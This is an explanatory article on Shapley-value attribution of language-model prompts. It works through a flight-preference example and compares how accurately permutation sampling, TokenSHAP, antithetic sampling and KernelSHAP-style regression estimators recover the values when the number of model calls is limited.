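# How reliable are Shapley attributions of language model prompts when model calls are limited?

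## What does a Shapley attribution of a prompt measure, and why must it be estimated?

A Shapley attribution of a prompt divides credit for a language model's response among the pieces of the prompt, which may be tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes as units), whole words, sentences or documents. Each piece receives one number, positive if the piece raised a chosen measure of the response on average and negative if it lowered it. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule for calculating these numbers in the early 1950s as part of cooperative game theory, which studies how people who earn something together can divide it. Machine-learning researchers later used the rule to explain the predictions of classifiers, and since 2024 several groups have applied it to prompts. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it also works on models whose internals are inaccessible.

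People use Shapley attributions for different reasons. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) divides the usefulness of a model-written summary among its source documents, so that a platform could pay the people who wrote them. *RepoShapley* (Huo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to snippets of retrieved code to drop the ones that mislead a code-writing model. The same terms apply in every case, and one short prompt is enough to introduce them.

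### The flight question

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) studies language models that stand in for human respondents in market research. The main example in its November 2026 version is a four-line prompt. The first line is a question about which of two flights from Chicago to Atlanta the model prefers. Flight A costs $200 and takes 5 hours, while Flight B costs $350 and takes 2 hours. The last line is an instruction to answer with a single letter, A or B.

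The players are the pieces of the prompt that can receive credit. Mohammadi divides the prompt into 49 players: the two prices and two travel times (each with its unit), the 38 other words, the four punctuation marks that follow a price or a time, and the three line breaks. Spaces are not players, because deleting one would join the pieces on either side.

A coalition is any set of players left in the prompt while the others are absent. An underscore replaces each absent word. Absent line breaks and split-off punctuation marks are deleted instead, since an underscore replacing the comma after a price would stick to the price. When every player is absent, the prompt is a row of underscores. This is the reference from which all credit is measured. It is a declared starting point but hardly a neutral one, because a row of underscores can strongly affect a model's output. A model can also infer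 missing words from those that remain.

The score is the single number computed from the model's response to a coalition. Here it is the log-odds of answering "A":

$$f(x)=\log\frac{p(A;x)}{p(B;x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and the two probabilities, read directly from the model, are rescaled to sum to one. The score is positive when A is the likelier answer. Muse Glimmer, one of the four models in the study, gave A a probability of 0.438 on the complete prompt, which makes a score of about −0.25. Mohammadi prefers log-odds to plain probabilities because probabilities bunch up near zero and one: a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 looks tiny, yet in log-odds it is a larger move than a rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

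Write $v(S)$ for the score of coalition $S$ minus the score of the reference. Now put the 49 players in some order, start from the row of underscores, and restore them one at a time, each in its original position in the text. Every restored player changes the score by some amount, and that amount is the player's contribution in this order. The Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all possible orders:

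$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\omega}\Big[v\big(S_i(\omega)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(S_i(\omega)\big)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of players, $\omega$ runs over the $n!$ orders, and $S_i(\omega)$ is the set of players that come before player $i$ in order $\omega$. The averaging matters because the pieces of a prompt interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, a price may change the score differently when "costs" comes before it than when it is surrounded only by underscores.

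Many papers write the same quantity as a sum over coalitions. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, use this form:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all players. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players of $S$ come before $i$. Adding up these shares for all coalitions of one size gives $1/n$, whatever the size. So in the flight prompt, the case in which a word joins last, with everything else already in place, carries 1/49 of the weight. In roughly half of the orders a word arrives when fewer than half of the others are present. Most of what enters the average is therefore the model's reaction to heavily masked text that nobody would send it.

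### A game small enough to solve by hand

Take a prompt with three players. Sentences a and b both state the same fact, and c is a question about it. The score is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and the model answers correctly when it sees the question and at least one of the two statements. Three players have six orders:

| Order | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
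| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The question completes the set in four orders of six, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Each statement does so in one order and gets 1/6. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the same game with traders who each own a single glove and can sell only a left and right pair, for one dollar. With one left glove and two right ones, the owner of the scarce left glove has a value of 0.667, and the owners of the duplicate right gloves have 0.167 each.

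Shapley's case for the rule is that no other rule has all of the following properties, usually called axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to the whole amount being divided, which for a prompt is the score of the complete prompt minus the score of the reference.
- **Symmetry.** Two players that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same value, as a and b do above.
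- **Null player.** A player that never changes the score, in any coalition, receives zero.
- **Additivity.** If a score is the sum of two other scores, each player's value is the sum of its values under the two.

The theorem determines how to divide the credit once someone has chosen the players, the reference and the score, but not how to choose them. It also assumes that each coalition has one fixed score. Naudot and colleagues show that efficiency can fail when a model samples its answers at random and the same coalition gets different scores on two calls.

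The left-out effect of a player, which takes fewer model calls to compute than the Shapley value, is how much the score falls when that player alone is removed from the complete prompt. In the three-player game it is 1 for the question and 0 for each statement, because either statement is enough to keep the score unchanged when the other is removed. Ye and Yoganarasimhan object to this in their setting, where two identical good documents would each get no credit, and a platform that dropped both as worthless would lose the whole value of the summary. Left-out effects can also sum to more than the score of the complete prompt. In an example from Naudot and colleagues, two players produce a score of 1 only together, so removing either one lowers the score by 1 and the two effects sum to 2. The Shapley value gives each player one half.

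The left-out effect is still valid, but it is narrower than the Shapley value because it measures only the effect of removing a player from the prompt as written. Computing it for every player takes one call per player plus one for the complete prompt. If the players did not interact, the two measures would agree for every player.

### From a generated text to one number

The flight question is easy to score because its answer is a single letter. Most prompts produce sentences, which must be converted to numbers before the formula can be applied. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls a function that does this a "scalarizer" and compares several.

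If the model's probabilities are available, the usual choice is the log-probability of the original answer. The analyst keeps the answer that the model gave to the complete prompt. For each coalition, the model then receives the partial prompt followed by that same answer, and the analyst reads off how probable each token of the answer was, given the partial prompt and the answer tokens before it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average over the tokens:

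$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},x\big)$$

with $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$ the tokens of the original answer. The model writes nothing new. Additivity is convenient here, since the attributions for the separate answer tokens add up to the attribution for their summed log-probability.

Some companies' models return only text, or the probabilities of just a few top tokens. The model then writes a new answer to each partial prompt, and a second program measures how similar it is to the original answer. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) converts each answer into a list of word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily (TF-IDF), and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when the answers share no words. Monteiro Paes and colleagues try subtler comparisons, such as the similarity of embeddings (numerical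 representations of meaning) and a model that judges whether one answer entails the other.

Similarity scores can miss changes in the model's probabilities. If a partial prompt lowers the probability of "A" from 0.9 to 0.6, a model that always gives its most likely answer still outputs "A", and the similarity stays at 1. For a two-letter choice, Mohammadi suggests sampling the reply many times to estimate the probabilities, which requires more calls and adds sampling error. The problem may be milder with longer answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some text-only scores produced attributions that closely resembled those from log-probabilities, though how closely depended on the model and the task.

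Huo and colleagues compared three scores for code completion, where the scored text is the known correct code and not the model's own answer. The scores were the log-likelihood of the correct code, a yes-or-no exact match, and edit similarity, which measures how few changes turn one string into another. A snippet that reveals the right type for a variable may make the correct code much more probable without producing it exactly, and exact match gives that snippet no credit. The model trained on log-likelihood labels completed code best. This is decent evidence that the smoother score provides more usable signal, although the test measured the trained model's completions and not the accuracy of the attributions.

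*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that rescoring an old answer and generating a new one address different questions. Suppose the prompt asks for a French translation of "The dog is black" and the answer is "Le chien est noir". When the model rescores "noir", its input already includes "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely whatever the prompt contains. The prompt therefore gets credit only for what those words don't already determine. The effect can be large. In Nguyen's experiment on 120 trivia questions, where the answer's earlier tokens could also receive credit, those tokens received 29% of it and the question received 25%. The experiment used a gradient-based method, so the percentages may differ for Shapley values, but the model depends on its own earlier words whichever attribution method is used.

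### Why nobody computes the exact values

Each player is either in or out of a coalition, so $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions, and the formula uses the score of every one. Ten players form 1,024 coalitions and twenty form about a million. The 49 players of the flight prompt form about $5.6\times10^{14}$, and scoring them all at a thousand prompts a second would take almost 18,000 years.

Exact Shapley values can still be computed for small games. Mohammadi does this for a different game on the same flight question, where the players are eleven edits to the text and covering every combination takes 2,048 prompts. Ye and Yoganarasimhan work with eight retrieved reviews per query, which requires 255 summaries. That is feasible for one query but not for a platform that serves millions. Huo and colleagues find it impractical to run the model on every combination of even ten code snippets, so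 they compute exact Shapley values for a simple formula that approximates the model.

For the 49 words and line breaks, Mohammadi draws 1,000 random orders and averages each player's contributions over them. Each order takes 50 prompts, from the reference to the complete text, so explaining one short question takes about 50,000 model calls. Those calls still cover fewer than one coalition in ten billion. The budget, meaning the number of model calls allowed for one explanation, is usually far smaller. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, gives a couple of hundred calls as the minimum. On the flight prompt, 300 calls are enough for six orders, so each word's credit would be an average of six numbers.

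Such an estimate can differ from the exact Shapley value because of random sampling. If an analyst of the three-player game draws only the orders c, a, b and a, b, c, the estimates are 1/2 for a, 0 for b and 1/2 for c. One copy of the fact then looks as important as the question, and the other looks worthless. The estimates still add up to 1 because the contributions within any single order do, so a correct total does not show that they are accurate. Drawing more orders would bring the estimates towards the exact values of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The standard error measures the typical distance between an estimate and the exact value due to random sampling.

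Even an exact Shapley value does not establish that the model's answer depended on a sentence, so extra calls cannot settle that question. Sentence a has a Shapley value of 1/6, but the model gives the same answer when the sentence is deleted.

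## How large is the error when orders are sampled at random?

The simplest estimator keeps the definition of the Shapley value but averages over a random sample of the orders instead of all of them. Mann and Shapley used random orders in 1960 to study voting games based on the US Electoral College. Castro, Gómez and Tejada published a version for cooperative games in general in 2009, and Mohammadi's 1,000 orders come from the same method, permutation sampling. For a prompt, it works as follows:

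1. Shuffle the players into a random order.
2. Score the reference, then restore the players one at a time, scoring the prompt after each and recording how much the score changed.
3. Repeat with new orders until there are $T$ of them, then average each player's $T$ contributions.

Scoring one order of $n$ players takes $n+1$ calls and measures one contribution per player. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that this takes about half as many calls as measuring each contribution separately, because the score after one player joins is also the score before the next one does. The reference and the complete prompt are the same in every order and need scoring only once, so $T$ orders take roughly $T\times n$ calls.

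The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average over many runs. How far a single run tends to miss depends on how much a player's contribution varies from order to order. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of player $i$'s contributions (their typical distance from their own average), the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{T}}$$

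A player that adds the same amount in every order has a $\sigma_i$ of zero. All of the sampling error therefore comes from interactions, and a single order would be enough for a prompt whose pieces did not interact. Because $T$ is under a square root, halving the error takes four times the calls, which for the flight prompt means going from 50,000 to 200,000.

The standard errors that Mohammadi reports for Muse Glimmer can be used to estimate the error with fewer model calls. After 1,000 orders, the final "B." of the instruction had a Shapley value of −1.30 log-odds with a standard error of 0.05, and the price "$200" had a value of 0.19 with a standard error of 0.02. With six orders, or about 300 calls, both standard errors would be 13 times larger, about 0.65 and 0.26, and the error for the price would exceed its value. Of all 49 players, only "B." would still have a value about twice its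 standard error.

The spread also depends on the model. Mohammadi inserted the word "only" before the $200 price and ran 1,000 orders again. On Muse Glimmer, the word's attribution was 0.07 log-odds with a standard error of 0.01. On Gemma 4 31B, it was 0.09 with a standard error of 0.09, so about 50,000 calls were not enough to tell whether the word pushed the answer towards "A" or "B". Reducing that standard error to 0.01 would take about 80 times as many orders, or roughly four million calls.

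### Two cases that defeat a small budget

On a long prompt, the calls may run out before the first order is complete. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs 1,001 calls for one order. After 500 calls, 499 tokens have one contribution each and the other 501 have none. The 499 contributions are unrepresentative because they were all measured with more than half of the prompt missing.

Shorter prompts have a different problem, which is that some contributions are rare. Take a token that raises the score by 1, but only once nine particular other tokens are present. Any of the ten is equally likely to come last, so this token adds 1 in a tenth of the orders and 0 in the rest. Its Shapley value is 0.1, and

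$$\sigma=\sqrt{0.1\times 0.9}=0.3$$

Ten orders give a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{10}\approx 0.095$, almost as large as the true value. The estimate is exactly right in 39% of such runs, zero in 35%, and at least double the true value in 26%. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes $(0.3/0.01)^2=900$ orders, which is 45,000 calls for a prompt with 49 players and about 900,000 for one with 1,000.

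The runs that return zero would also give a misleading standard error of zero, because an analyst normally estimates $\sigma$ from the spread of the sampled contributions, and ten zeros have no spread.

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, have a related objection to the error bound that Castro and colleagues gave. That bound relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many samples roughly follows a bell curve. It holds exactly only as the number of samples goes to infinity, and for an unknown distribution of contributions nobody can say how far off it is at a finite number. Maleki and colleagues use two inequalities that hold for any number of samples. An estimate falls within $\varepsilon$ of the exact value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

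$$T\ge\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{or}\qquad T\ge\frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $r$ is the difference between the player's largest and smallest possible contributions. For the token that needs nine others, the bell curve suggests that about 860 orders bring the estimate within 0.02 of the exact value 95% of the time. The first inequality asks for 4,500 orders and the second for about 4,600, so certainty costs about five times as much. Someone also has to know $\sigma$ or $r$ beforehand, which is rarely possible with a language model.

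*Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) extends the second inequality to all players at once, and the number of orders needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of players. The paper adds that each order gets longer as players are added, and for prompts this matters more. With 1,000 tokens whose contributions all lie between 0 and 1, the same accuracy for every token takes about 13,000 orders of 1,000 calls each, or 13 million calls.

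Researchers often use far fewer orders. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) use 50 orders to rank about ten sentences by their estimated Shapley values, although they recommend more. With 50 orders, their error bound guarantees only that the sampling error is at most 0.49, at 95% confidence, when scores range from 0 to 1. Actual errors are probably much smaller, since the bound covers the worst case. Chen and colleagues could also have used more orders than most researchers can, because they compute scores with a small trained network instead of running a language model.

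### Sampled values against exact ones

Measuring the error directly requires sampling a game that has also been solved exactly. To get exact values, Mohammadi grouped the words of the flight prompt into ten spans, such as "costs $200", and scored all 1,024 coalitions on the model Qwen 3.8 27B. The table compares the sampled estimates with these values. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, the last column should stay constant.

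| Orders | Largest error among the ten spans (log-odds) | Error × √orders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.071 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 2.5 |

It nearly does, and all ten exact values fell within their 95% intervals at each of the three sample sizes. This is good evidence that the formula works in practice, though it comes from one prompt on one model. If the pattern also holds below 100 orders, the largest error with 300 calls (27 orders of ten spans) would be about 0.4 log-odds, enough to move a probability from 0.5 to 0.6. Sampling is unnecessary for a game this small, because even 100 orders take 1,100 calls if the analyst does not reuse scores, more than the exact solution.

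For the full game of 49 players, Mohammadi extended one run from 1,000 orders to 10,000, which took about 500,000 calls. The largest change in any word's value was 0.063 log-odds, and one estimate moved outside its earlier interval. The longer run includes the first 1,000 orders, so the two sets of estimates agree somewhat more closely than two separate runs would.

### What TokenSHAP estimates

TokenSHAP samples subsets of tokens rather than orders, although Horovicz and Goldshmidt present it as Monte Carlo estimation of Shapley values. It removes each token from the complete prompt in turn, which takes $n$ calls. It then adds a random selection of other subsets, whose number depends on a "sampling ratio" between 0 and 1. A token's value is the average text-similarity score of all the sampled subsets that contain it minus the average score of those that do not. TokenSHAP then normalizes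 the values.

At a ratio of zero, only the single removals remain. Write $L_i$ for the left-out effect of token $i$ and $\bar L$ for the average left-out effect. The subtraction then gives, before normalization,

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{n}{n-1}\,\big(L_i-\bar L\big)$$

This is the left-out effect on a shifted scale, so it ranks the tokens in the same order. In the three-player game of the previous section, the question gets 1 and each copy of the fact gets −1/2, whereas their Shapley values are 2/3 and 1/6.

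Even scoring every subset would not produce Shapley values, because the difference between the two averages would then be the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight. The Shapley value gives every coalition *size* the same weight, so very small and very large coalitions count for much more. In the three-player game, the Banzhaf values are 3/4 for the question and 1/4 for each statement. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, study estimators that reuse every sampled score for every player in this way. They prove that, within a family of averages that includes the Banzhaf value, the Shapley value and the left-out effect, only the Banzhaf value has an efficient estimator of this kind.

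In between, mixing single removals with random subsets creates an artefact. Suppose a prompt has 49 tokens, the 49 single removals score 0.9 on average, and 100 random subsets, each with about half the tokens, average 0.3. A token with no effect is present in 48 of the single removals and about 50 of the random subsets, which together average 0.59. It is absent from one single removal and about 50 random subsets, which average 0.31. The difference of 0.28 becomes the token's attribution, even though the token has no effect. Every token's attribution is inflated by about the same amount, so the ranking may be preserved, but the sizes no longer mean much.

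The sampling ratio is also hard to use on longer prompts because it is a fraction of all subsets. With 49 tokens, a ratio of one in a billion means more than 500,000 calls. An adaptation of the TokenSHAP code on Hugging Face sets the ratio to zero by default, so it returns rescaled left-out effects. The published pseudocode, followed literally, gives the same result at any ratio because it takes the minimum of $n$ and the requested number of subsets. Horovicz and Goldshmidt presumably meant the maximum.

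One of two tests of TokenSHAP inserted random words into prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and checked whether the inserted words received less importance than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for ratings by the model Llama 3, and 0.017 for random scores. Since random scores don't depend on which words were inserted, a gap of 0.017 can arise by chance, and TokenSHAP's gap is only about twice as large. The test also does not measure how far TokenSHAP's scores are from the exact Shapley values.

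The second test does compare estimates with "true" Shapley values, at ratios from 0 to 1. Horovicz and Goldshmidt report that a few extra subsets may add noise without improving accuracy much, and that accuracy rises above that of lower ratios only when the ratio reaches about 0.4. A ratio of 0.4 requires about 400 calls for ten tokens and more than 400,000 for twenty. The preprint gives no formula for the "true" values, which could be Banzhaf values if they were calculated with the same subtraction.

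Horovicz and Goldshmidt acknowledge that random sampling makes the scores vary between runs and that this can affect reproducibility "in sensitive applications". They call the variation slight in the preprint but don't measure it in either version. At a sampling ratio of zero, nothing is sampled at random, so two runs can differ only if the model's answers differ.

### Choosing the orders more carefully

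An analyst who stays with orders can try to reduce the error without paying for more calls. Antithetic sampling follows each random order with its exact reverse. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation between player $i$'s contributions in an order and in its reverse, the variance (the square of the standard error) over $T$ orders becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{T}\,(1+\rho_i)$$

Reversal therefore improves a player's estimate exactly when the correlation is negative. According to the climate-model paper, a positive correlation can make the estimate worse than independent orders would.

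Pairing each order with its reverse works best when a prompt's players interact only in pairs. Any partner of a word comes before it in one order and after it in the other, so the average over the two orders contains half of each joint effect, which is exactly the word's Shapley share. One order and its reverse therefore give the exact value for every player. The gain is smaller when interactions involve more players. The token that needs nine others can never come last of the ten in both an order and its reverse, but the correlation between its contributions in the two orders is only −1/9, so the number of orders needed falls only from 900 to 800.

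If a word changes the score only when two other words are both present or both absent, it contributes the same amount in an order and in its reverse, so the second order adds no information about it. Something similar may happen in the flight prompt. Restoring "B." first changed Muse Glimmer's score by −4.94 log-odds and restoring it last changed it by −2.00, while the average over all orders was only −1.30. The first and last values are both below the average, which pushes up the correlation between an order and its reverse, but two positions out of 49 are too few to determine its sign.

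Antithetic sampling does well in experiments outside language. Mitchell and colleagues compared five existing methods on six tabular datasets, using decision-tree models whose Shapley values they could compute exactly, and antithetic sampling had the smallest error every time. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) found that it often converged more than twice as fast on well-conditioned data but helped little on poorly conditioned data, where some variables nearly duplicate others. Prompts that repeat information may be more like the poorly conditioned data. Mitchell and colleagues left out language tasks because solving for the Shapley values was too difficult, so their ranking of the methods may not carry over.

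They also developed an extension that draws up to $2(n-1)$ mutually balanced orders at a time. It did better than reversed pairs as the number of orders grew, and about as well when there were few. For the flight prompt, one full set has 96 orders and takes 4,800 calls.

Stratified sampling divides a player's contributions into groups, called strata, samples each group separately and combines the averages. The usual strata are the player's positions in the order, such as first or second. This removes the error from drawing too many early or late positions by chance. Maleki and colleagues explain that the gain is largest when contributions are similar within a stratum and very different between strata. In a prompt of exactly ten tokens, the token that needs nine others adds 0 in the first nine positions and 1 in the last, so one sample per position gives its exact value. In a longer prompt,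 position predicts the token's contribution much less well, because some of the nine others may still be missing when it arrives late.

However, covering every position for every player takes at least $2n^2$ sampled contributions in the version that Mitchell and colleagues tested, and they had to leave that version out for their datasets with 90 and 107 columns. The flight prompt would need 4,802 contributions, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens would need two million. Reversed pairs have no such minimum, and 300 calls are enough for three pairs on the flight prompt.

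## Do regression and surrogate estimators get more out of the same calls?

Permutation sampling uses each coalition's score to estimate the contributions of only two players, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. A regression uses the same score for every player, since every player is either in the coalition or out of it. In benchmarks against exact Shapley values, a good regression needs roughly a third to an eighth as many calls as permutation sampling to reach the same accuracy. This gain depends on having more calls than players, and there is little evidence about smaller budgets.

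### Shapley values as regression coefficients

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, starts from a very simple surrogate. It assigns one number $\phi_i$ to each player and predicts the score of a coalition by adding up its members' numbers. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, write the fit as the minimum of

$$\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subsetneq N} w(S)\Big(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

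under the constraint that the $\phi_i$ add up to $v(N)$, the whole amount being divided. With these weights and this constraint, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values.

The weights favour coalitions with very few players or nearly all of them. KernelSHAP cannot score every coalition, so it samples them in proportion to their weights. In the flight prompt, about 23% of the draws contain a single player or all but one.

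In the three-player game, where a and b state the same fact and c is the question, all six coalitions in the sum happen to have the same weight. The best fit gives the exact Shapley values, which are 1/6 for a, 1/6 for b and 2/3 for c. But the surrogate predicts the coalition scores badly. For example, it gives the question alone a score of 2/3, when the true score is 0. The attributions are still correct because the misfits balance out over the full set of coalitions. They no longer balance in a random sample, which causes the sampling error. If the players did not interact, there would be no misfit, and $n-1$ suitably chosen coalitions would give the exact values.

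Mayer and Wüthrich also derive a formula for the standard error of KernelSHAP. It closely matched the observed spread with 256 draws, but the game had four players and so only 14 coalitions to draw from. This result is weak evidence for using the formula on a prompt, where a sample covers a tiny fraction of the coalitions.

### What happens with fewer coalitions than players

The constraint on the sum leaves $n-1$ unknown credits, and each scored coalition supplies one equation. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that the solution is unique only if $n-1$ of these equations are independent, meaning none follows from the others. With fewer independent equations, infinitely many sets of credits fit the scores perfectly.

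Suppose an analyst of the three-player game scores only the reference, the complete prompt and the coalition of a and c. The model answers correctly for that coalition, so a and c must have a total credit of 1, which leaves 0 for b. Any split between a and c fits these scores equally well. Choosing the split with the smallest sum of squares gives 1/2 to each, while choosing one with the fewest nonzero credits gives everything to either a or c. Adding a criterion like these is called regularisation, and here it determines the split.

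For a 1,000-token prompt, 500 calls cover the reference, the complete prompt and 498 other coalitions. Those 498 coalitions and the constraint give at most 499 equations for 1,000 unknowns, so the regularisation has to determine the rest.

Two common Python libraries do this in different ways. SHAP makes $2n+2{,}048$ calls by default, or 4,048 for 1,000 tokens, so calls run short only if the user sets a lower number. Since version 0.47.0, however, it also keeps only ten players by default. It selects them with a lasso, a regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so pushes many of them to zero, and then divides all the credit among the ten. In the flight prompt, at least 39 of the 49 players would get exactly zero, however many calls the user makes. A zero may therefore mean only that a player narrowly missed selection. With 500 calls and ten remaining unknowns, the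 final fit has a unique solution, which can hide how uncertain the selection was.

Captum makes 25 calls by default, two of which score the reference and the complete prompt. It fits a linear regression without a penalty and replaces the exact constraint with a weight of one million on those two scores. For the flight prompt, this leaves 23 random coalitions for 49 players. The scikit-learn solver it uses normally returns the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, so players that appear in exactly the same sampled coalitions receive equal credit. With the default number of calls, the attributions for a prompt of ordinary length therefore depend heavily on the solver. Captum's documentation recommends grouping the inputs into a small number of features, and its example uses 200 calls for 16 features.

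### Scoring each coalition together with its complement

Most newer estimators use paired sampling. Whenever they score a coalition, they also score its complement, which consists of all the players that the coalition leaves out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this helps. Any score can be split into an odd and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}{2}$$

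The even part does not affect the Shapley values. Suppose a score $v$ is always the same for a coalition and its complement. If player $i$ joins after the players in $S$, it contributes $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. In the reversed order, it joins after the other players outside $S$ and contributes $v(S)-v(S\cup\{i\})$, so the two contributions cancel. Pairing removes the noise that the even part would otherwise add to the estimate.

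Paired KernelSHAP is therefore exact when players interact only in pairs, provided it has $n-1$ independent coalitions and their complements. For the flight prompt this takes 98 calls, including the reference and the complete prompt. Averaging over one order and its reverse is also exact in this case and takes the same number of calls. The coalitions along the reversed order are the complements of those along the original, so the two methods can score the same prompts.

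Pairing each coalition with its complement is a disadvantage at very small budgets. Because the attributions must sum to a fixed total, the surrogate's prediction for a coalition determines its prediction for the complement, so the second call adds no independent equation. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then needs about 2,000 calls instead of 1,000 before the solution is unique.

Pairing usually helps at larger budgets, but this isn't guaranteed. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that, in large samples, a given number of pairs does at least as well as the same number of single coalitions, but the pairs require twice as many calls. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that, for a fixed number of calls, pairing halves the number of independent observations, which can outweigh its benefit. But in their tests with 10,000 calls, unpaired sampling did worse on every dataset.

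Random orders have an advantage over regression when a prompt has two parts that do not interact. A single order then gives each part its exact total, and only the division within the parts remains uncertain. KernelSHAP lacks this property. In a five-player example from Mayer and Wüthrich, one order and its reverse gave the first player its exact value of −0.8153, while KernelSHAP with 100 random pairs gave −0.8593. Five players have only 15 such pairs, so the sample probably included all of them, in which case the error came from drawing some pairs more or less often than their weights prescribe.

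Leverage SHAP, introduced in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024), reduces this kind of error by drawing coalitions without replacement. It also samples them by leverage, which measures how much the fit depends on a coalition's equation because the other equations cannot replace it. For this regression, that amounts to drawing every coalition size equally often and adjusting the weights afterwards. In the flight prompt, the share of draws with one player or all but one falls from 23% to 4%. Musco and Witter prove that a number of calls nearly proportional to the number of players is enough for a good approximation.

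### Better surrogates, and the bias they bring

Leverage SHAP still fits a linear surrogate, which ignores interactions. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that weighted averages, regressions and their combinations all have the same main source of error, which depends on how the estimator samples coalitions and how closely its surrogate follows the scores. A surrogate that captures interactions can therefore reduce the number of calls needed. One candidate is a set of decision trees, whose own Shapley values can be calculated exactly without calling the language model again.

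However, those are the Shapley values of the trees, not of the model. If the surrogate cannot reproduce the model's scores, the two sets of values may differ even after unlimited calls. In the three-player game, for example, fitting an additive surrogate to all eight coalitions with equal weights and without the constraint gives the Banzhaf values, 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, each 1/12 higher than the Shapley value. More calls could not remove this error, because every coalition has already been scored. KernelSHAP avoids it only because of its weights and constraint.

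Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, correct the bias by estimating the Shapley values of whatever the surrogate missed. Since Shapley values are additive, the value of the score equals the value of the surrogate $f$ plus the value of the residual $v-f$. With $m$ coalitions drawn with probabilities $D(S)$, the estimate is

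$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(f)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{S}\big[v(S)-f(S)\big]\frac{c_i(S)}{D(S)}$$

where the sum runs over the sampled coalitions. The coefficient $c_i(S)$ is $(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!/n!$ if player $i$ is in $S$ and $-|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$ if it is not. In the three-player game, the residual has a Shapley value of −1/12 for every player, and adding it restores the exact answer.

The correction is noisy, but the noise grows with the residuals and not with the scores, so a good surrogate keeps it small. Trees overfit the coalitions they are trained on, so the residuals on those coalitions are too small, and so is the correction. To make the estimate unbiased, Witter and colleagues divide the sample into ten parts, train ten surrogates that each leave out one part, and correct each surrogate on the part it left out. Skipping this step typically made the error 1.8 times as large for trees. The split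 hardly matters for a linear surrogate. Without it, the correction is exactly zero and the method is identical to Leverage SHAP.

*PolySHAP* (2026) avoids bias in a different way, by adding interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression and then dividing each term's coefficient equally among its players. The score of the three-player game can be written as $ac+bc-abc$, where each letter is 1 if that player is present and 0 otherwise. The question, $c$, receives half of each of the first two terms and loses a third of the last, so its Shapley value is $1/2+1/2-1/3=2/3$. Like KernelSHAP, this regression gives the exact Shapley values once it includes every coalition, whichever interactions the analyst adds.

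The number of terms is a problem because the regression needs more scored coalitions than it has terms. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, with paired sampling, adding all the two-player terms gives the same result as a linear fit. Only three-player terms can improve the result, and the flight prompt has 18,424 of them, while a 1,000-token prompt has about 166 million.

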